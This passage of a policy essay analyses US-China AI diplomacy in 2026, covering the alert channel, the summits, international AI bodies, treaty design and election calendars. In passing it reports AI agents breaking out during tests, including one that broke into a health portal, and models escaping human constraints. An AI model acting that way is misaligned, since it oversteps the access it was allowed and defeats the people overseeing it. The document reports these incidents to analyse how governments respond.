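In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to pace the development of the most advanced models so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. According to ABC News, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Altman scaled back development at OpenAI, writing that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness.

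The essay said that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation, but it also urged the United States to hold back China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on sales of advanced chips. Both governments could therefore find something in it to reject. Trump had already dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, and he wrote on social media that whoever wins AI wins. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, adds that each power saw the other as the problem.

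That week is hard to explain with the timing hypothesis. Washington and Beijing quarreled even though they were reacting to the same text, about the same risk, within two or three days of each other.

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Xi Jinping was already in Washington for the first Chinese state visit to the United States since 2015.

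### What the September summit agreed

Governments had expected little of the summit, and AI was one subject among many. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea, Russia and tolls on international waterways among the others. According to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

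The plan for a US-China dialogue on AI predated the July breaches. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the summit's discussion of AI "surprisingly muted" and noted that China had given no date for the dialogue. The American government had not issued a matching statement when CSIS wrote, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of the plan. The first session took place in September, just before Xi's visit, as part of the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

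The incidents probably added urgency and the alert channel. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risk had moved AI to the top of the summit's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A channel for reporting incidents is also an obvious response to a summer of them. As with the ozone hole and SARS, the shock strengthened a process that had already started. This modestly supports the timing hypothesis, because a plan that had no date in May had a date and an extra component by September, even though the rivalry between the two countries had not eased.

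Atlantic Council (2026) analysts pointed out in May that the leaders were already due to meet in September, November and December, a schedule that matched the end of a truce in their trade war. The meetings were scheduled because of tariffs, not the shock, and they gave AI safety a place on the agenda.

The alert channel resembles the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, but it had no agreed guidelines to start from. On 2 October 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, declared that the policy window had opened. People involved on the Chinese side told its writers that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The commentary named three subjects:

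1. A shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
2. The rules for reporting incidents: which ones, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report.
3. A place for AI within the wider exchanges between the two countries, with more countries taking part.

The first two are roughly what the IAEA's experts had settled for nuclear accidents by 1985.

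### November

Both governments continued to address AI after the summit. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The administration had also set up a pre-release review of the most advanced models, which the German Marshall Fund describes as voluntary in name only. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems. That month the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language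 on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

On 10 November Bessent said the Americans wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report republished by ChinaTechNews.com. He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

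Other American actions that week had different aims. By 15 November the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technology and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

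Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

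Trump gave a different impression the same day in an interview with NBC. He said he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes well beyond what Biden and Xi said in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the public learned of it through a television interview with one side's finance minister, and eight days later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither government had explained how it would work.

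The promised November round of the dialogue had left no public record of a separate session by early December. The leaders' talks in Shenzhen on 19 November covered AI, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system, and a caption to the article still described the round as set for November. Officials may have met quietly, the governments may count the Shenzhen talks as the November round, or the date may have slipped. The governments have published no definition of a serious incident and no procedure for reporting one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

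### What the midterms changed

The US held midterm elections on 3 November, while these events were unfolding. Kleine and Minaudier's work on EU laws suggests that negotiations slow down in the 60 days before a close election, a period that began here on 4 September. Trump and Xi agreed on their dialogue and alert channel 40 days before the vote. This single case doesn't refute an average effect, and the president was not on the ballot, but the campaign evidently did not prevent a deal.

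Trump's own statements give the best before-and-after comparison:

| Date in 2026 | Trump's position on AI risk |
|---|---|
| 14 September | Calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
| 24–25 September | Agrees with Xi on a dialogue and an alert channel, but says he is reluctant to add guardrails |
| 4 October | Announces the task force |
| Early November | Says "I don't mind guardrails", if they do not leave the United States far behind China |
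| 19 November | Favours "minimum guardrails" with China, but opposes "any form of robust regulation" |

The change in tone came mostly before the vote, in late September and October, and the talk of guardrails continued afterward. The campaign could explain the change, since a president with worried voters has reason to look careful, but then one might have expected the talk to stop after the vote. Trump was no friendlier to regulation in November than in September. He still wanted to stay ahead of China and did not want binding rules.

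Polls do not show whether voters pushed him. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, while a tenth were more excited than concerned. The survey predates the breakouts, so it cannot show whether they changed anyone's views.

Campaign donors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose what it saw as excessive AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. These sums show that companies and investors thought AI policy was worth spending on, but they don't measure what voters wanted.

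The vote had little direct effect on talks with China, because the president stayed in office and neither a dialogue nor an alert channel needs the consent of Congress. The new Congress, which will not sit until January 2027, could matter if it gave American officials the power to demand incident reports from companies, because the government can only pass on warnings it receives.

### Deadlock or divided attention

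Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, had predicted something like this. They argue that international AI governance is failing because of the political economy of AI, and that better-designed summits will not fix it. American companies dominate the industry, so the United States has no reason to limit them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods. Both powers think the winner of the AI race would gain an advantage its rival could not match. Middle powers want investment and access, so they have little interest in strict rules. International institutions cannot enforce anything on the main players.

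They do allow that a crisis could speed up decisions and weaken those who would normally veto them, until governments see inaction as worse than coordination.

Events that autumn support much of this. Governments agreed readily where their interests coincided, as in the nine-government pact, which was directed at China. Nobody proposed a joint limit on training or an inspection of either side's laboratories that both the United States and China could consider. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as vital to global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

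Wilkinson and colleagues also described AI as a peripheral concern to decision-makers and expected this to change within two years, but it changed in about six months. AI went from a muted subject in May to the top of the agenda in September, and the two governments still agreed to very little. This counts against inattention as the main obstacle to coordination.

A defender of the timing hypothesis might answer, with some justification, that attention was divided by subject. American officials talked about Chinese models used in cyberattacks and the chips needed to stay ahead. Chinese officials talked about containment and about the UN, which they want as the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But American officials worry about Chinese models, and Chinese officials about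 chip controls, because the two countries are competing, not because of the news cycle. The difference in subject is therefore hardly a separate explanation from rivalry.

The claim that attention was cut short is even weaker. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time. If anything, officials had too little time to prepare.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). The nuclear example is useful because governments have decades of practice and existing texts in that field.

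The deadlock argument also has a similar weakness to the theory of focusing events. If a shock counts as a crisis only when it is bad enough to make rivals cooperate, then every shock that fails to do so will confirm the argument. One could reasonably say that the summer's breaches were not severe enough, since they did little lasting damage and the victims named in the German Marshall Fund's account were in the United States and Europe. But anyone who says so should be able to state, before the next shock, how severe it would have to be to make rivals cooperate.

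The alert channel can help show which of the two explanations is better. Chatham House's reasons for deadlock apply to it only weakly, because it would not slow any company down or give anyone access to model weights, though each alert would tell a rival that a company's security had failed. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents together in 1984, when their relations were bad. If the two governments publish thresholds and contact points in the coming months while their rivalry is as strong as ever, then lack of preparation will be the better explanation for why the channel was still undefined in early December. If they are still discussing the channel a year from now, after several more meetings, it will be hard to explain the delay by lack of preparation.

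## Standing bodies and agreements prepared in advance

Trump and Xi meet only a few times a year, so officials will have to write most of the alert channel's rules between meetings, while their leaders attend to other things. Several international bodies on AI already work this way. Most of them were set up in 2023 or 2024, before the American reversal of 2025, so their record shows how much joint work can continue when governments are not paying attention at the same time.

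| Body | Who takes part | Latest result | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on testing, July 2026 | Methods that members may adopt |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts | Second full edition, February 2026 | Nothing; it reviews evidence |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Nothing; it reviews evidence |
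| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | First session, July 2026 | Nothing binding |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | First ratification, May 2026 | Binding duties, once five signatories have ratified |

### The institutes that dropped the word "safety"

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, governments promised to connect their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU founded the network that November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the American election.

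Its two leading members soon changed their priorities. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

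All ten members stayed in the network. The American government had a reason to stay, because the work now suited it. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, wrote that the consensus emerging among members reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The network kept the United States by narrowing the subject of its work, much as the organisers in New Delhi kept every major power by leaving risk out of the declaration.

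The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. It explains how independent testers should run automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. The guidance says testers should always score different models by the same criteria, but may adapt their prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do. They should record every change and check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

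Testing methods would matter in any agreement that set limits by capability. Suppose institutes in two countries give a model the same 100 problems. One uses a plain prompt and the model solves 30, while the other spends a week improving its prompts and the model solves 60. If the agreed limit were 50, the model would be legal in the first country and illegal in the second.

However, the guidance leaves out the tests closest to the summer's breakouts: tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so it does not address the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had asked for in Seoul two years earlier. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, says the next guidance will pay particular attention to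 agents.

Members don't have to follow the guidance, and an institute can also lose influence at home. A June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CAISI has testing agreements with five leading companies, but it is unclear whether its tests will be used in the new arrangement.

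A standing institute can still be useful when attention returns. In April 2026, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Other governments then asked to learn from the institute's work. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would cooperate with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

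### Scientists who advise but do not recommend

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An edition has come out before every summit since. The 3 February 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

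The report kept to that timetable through a change of government in Britain and the summits' turn towards economic growth, but it lost its influence on the summits. Within weeks of each of the last two editions, governments signed declarations in Paris and New Delhi that hardly mentioned the risks the scientists had described.

The UN has created a scientific panel on AI and an accompanying forum for governments. The UN says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. In July 2026 they presented the panel's findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to every UN member. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

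Participants in a Brookings discussion noted that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue may meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue, the panel will work for almost two years without the forum it was meant to inform.

The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. This probably protects the panel from changes of government, since it gives ministers no policy advice to accept or reject. But it leaves the harder work of agreeing on policy to the Dialogue, whose members want different things. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Two months later, governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the safeguards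 and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke argues that scientific bodies lose authority if they neglect either political realities or their independence from politics. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

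The scientists may have influenced vocabulary more than declarations. The Safety Report sorts risks into misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems. According to an anonymous summary of the Brookings discussion, participants said the same three categories now appear in Chinese AI law and guide risk tracking there. If they are right, American and Chinese officials can start their planned classification of AI risks from terms that both sides have seen before.

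### Signing one after another

Governments that cannot all pay attention at once can still join the same treaty if it stays open. One example is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Ten signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU. The other eleven signed later, nearly all of them after the American reversal. Montenegro signed on the day of the American election, Canada and Japan during the Paris summit, and Albania in June 2026.

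Ratification has gone much more slowly. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so three of the 15 member states that have signed must still ratify, along with one other signatory. Even if they all did so this month, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. The United States remains a signatory, but its signature imposes few obligations without ratification.

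The convention would also do little about the most serious risks. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government might argue that this exemption does not cover an agent that broke into a health portal during a test. Each Party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and the EU says it will rely on its AI Act.

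An amendment to the convention takes effect only when every Party has accepted it, so one distracted government can hold up all the others. Under the International Health Regulations, by contrast, a government that does nothing accepts the amendment. To leave the convention, a Party needs only to give notice and wait three to four months.

Governments that sign in sequence therefore don't need a shared policy window, but early members must stay while others join. Suppose six governments join, one a year, and each member has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that nobody has left when the sixth joins is about 21 percent. If each member's yearly chance of leaving is 2 percent instead, the chance that nobody has left is about 74 percent.

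Early members also bear burdens that their rivals avoid. A treaty can reduce this problem by taking effect only after particular countries have ratified it, so that no country is bound before its main competitors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries and is still not in force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a less demanding condition and took effect in 1970 without France and China, which had nuclear weapons. Both joined in 1992.

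The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Until those two countries joined, an AI treaty would cover only the remaining tenth, even if every other country had joined. It could still protect users and set common definitions, but it could not limit the training of most frontier models.

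Pax Silica, a third example, suggests that sequential signing works best when the signatories' interests already align. This American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI began in December 2025. Ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and Argentina, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Membership was non-binding, and many members hoped it would help them keep access to American models.

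### Texts, triggers and crisis mandates

The convention took years to write. Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect deep cooperation on AI only after a crisis, want governments to do that slow work beforehand. Their proposal for "off-the-shelf" agreements has roughly three steps:

1. Before a crisis, governments settle the scope, the main obligations, the wording and an outline of how to check compliance. They put off enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty.
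2. They write the text in modules, so that they can later choose the parts that fit the sector and the kind of harm.
3. After a crisis, they adopt the relevant modules and use existing institutions to carry them out.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a precedent. It added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. But its drafters were amending a treaty that already had members, procedures and a record of success. AI has no equivalent treaty, so drafters would have to establish these as well.

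A more basic difficulty is that the first step requires rivals to agree on the main obligations, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say that rivalry makes agreement nearly impossible. They answer that governments can discuss a draft more freely because it commits nobody. This is plausible for a reporting rule but much less so for a limit on training. Putting off the hard questions can also delay a treaty. Governments postponed the Pandemic Agreement's terms for sharing pathogens and still cannot open the treaty for signature.

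Triggers are meant to shorten the delay between an event and a response. Governments would define in advance the conditions that activate emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a company, restrict a system temporarily or alert other countries. Courts would supervise the use of these powers. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest international "red lines". Crossing one, for example by using AI to design a biological weapon, would start an agreed procedure, such as reporting the incident.

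A trigger works best when officials can measure it without much judgement. The EU's computing threshold brings a model under stricter rules without a new political decision each time. The American threshold was equally clear but ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. An incident is harder to measure than a training run, because somebody has to learn that it happened, decide that it was serious enough and attribute it to a particular system. The Australian government did not hear of the Medicare breach for about three months, so no trigger could have operated before then. Even with full information, a government that does not want to act can dispute the facts, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that whether prepared measures are used depends on political will at the time.

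They would therefore give the AI institutes a formal role in crises, with staff close to political leaders and money to support the work. The institutes' network could send rapid-response teams to help diagnose an incident, as the World Health Organization sends medical experts to an outbreak. Because companies hold most of the information, they would set up emergency channels to governments.

The network is a sensible base for such teams, but it has no Chinese member, and both American and Chinese models misbehaved in tests in 2026. An institute that announced a crisis would be judging companies that give it access voluntarily, and its government could change its mandate again. Crisis powers would make an institute more useful, but they would also give politicians more reason to control it.

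The strongest evidence for preparing early comes from national laws. The writer gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gives three American examples:

- The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the financial collapse.
- A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.
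- Officials had wanted many of the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act before the attacks of September 2001.

These examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they do not show how often prepared proposals go unused. As gabsherm acknowledges, the proposals all came from inside government, which makes the examples less encouraging for outside advocates. The PATRIOT Act also shows that legislators in a crisis can pass a measure they would otherwise have examined more carefully.

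Advocates of preparation add that officials who have never heard of loss of control may treat an escaped agent as an ordinary computer breach. That seems right, so preparation should include teaching officials what to look for as well as drafting texts. Preparation would not have made the United States and China want the same treaty, but it might have given them a definition of a serious incident before September.

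### Rules that few people watch

Some rules may not need a policy window. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters seldom followed the subject, so parties and legislatures mostly left it to organised managers, who had more expertise and lobbying capacity than anyone else. When a subject becomes prominent, politicians have more reason to take back control of it, and business loses part of its advantage.

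The institutes agreed on testing methods with little public notice, and nuclear experts also drew little notice when they wrote the guidelines later used after Chernobyl. Both cases are evidence against the claim that governments need political attention to act. A lapse in attention may even help technical work, because ministers have no audience to impress and less reason to quarrel.

But Culpepper's main point was that business wins when few people are watching. AI companies would gain from having a single testing method in place of ten, so quiet work on methods could go well. But limits on training would hurt them, so quiet talks on that subject would more likely end without any. Work that gets little attention can also be slow, and late technical standards were one reason the EU postponed part of its AI Act. AI is also no longer a quiet subject in Washington or Beijing, so quiet politics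 is now most likely in the details of testing and reporting.

### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

A list of dates makes it easier to judge Kleine's advice to schedule talks around elections. In the table, a government counts as busy during the 60 days before a national election or a Chinese party congress, and during a new leader's first six months. The United States also counts as busy from the first presidential primaries of 2028 until the next president takes office in January 2029. The last column covers only the United States, China, Britain and France.

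| Period | Elections and political dates | AI meetings and deadlines | Governments not busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-February 2027 | New UN secretary-general and US Congress begin work | Next International AI Safety Report, if it keeps its usual timing | All four |
| Mid-February to July 2027 | French presidential election, from April | Second UN Global Dialogue, New York, May | United States, China, Britain |
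| August to October 2027 | Spanish election due by August; Chinese party congress expected in the autumn | None fixed | United States, Britain |
| November and December 2027 | Italian election due by December | First postponed AI Act duties apply, 2 December | All four from mid-November |
| January to August 2028 | American primaries; Taiwanese and South Korean elections | Remaining postponed duties apply, 2 August | China, Britain, France |
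| September to December 2028 | American presidential election, 7 November | None fixed | China, Britain, France |
| During 2027 | | AI summit in Geneva | Depends on the month |

Early elections could change these dates. Britain need not hold a general election until August 2029. This matters because Britain coordinates the institutes' network and houses the Safety Report's staff.

On this broad definition, all four governments have clear calendars for only about three of the 24 months. That rises to more than 17 months if only the 60 days before a vote or congress count as busy. The EU data support the shorter period, but new governments are slow to ratify treaties, which gives some support to the longer one. The United States and China alone share nine clear months even on the broad definition, including every month from January to July 2027.
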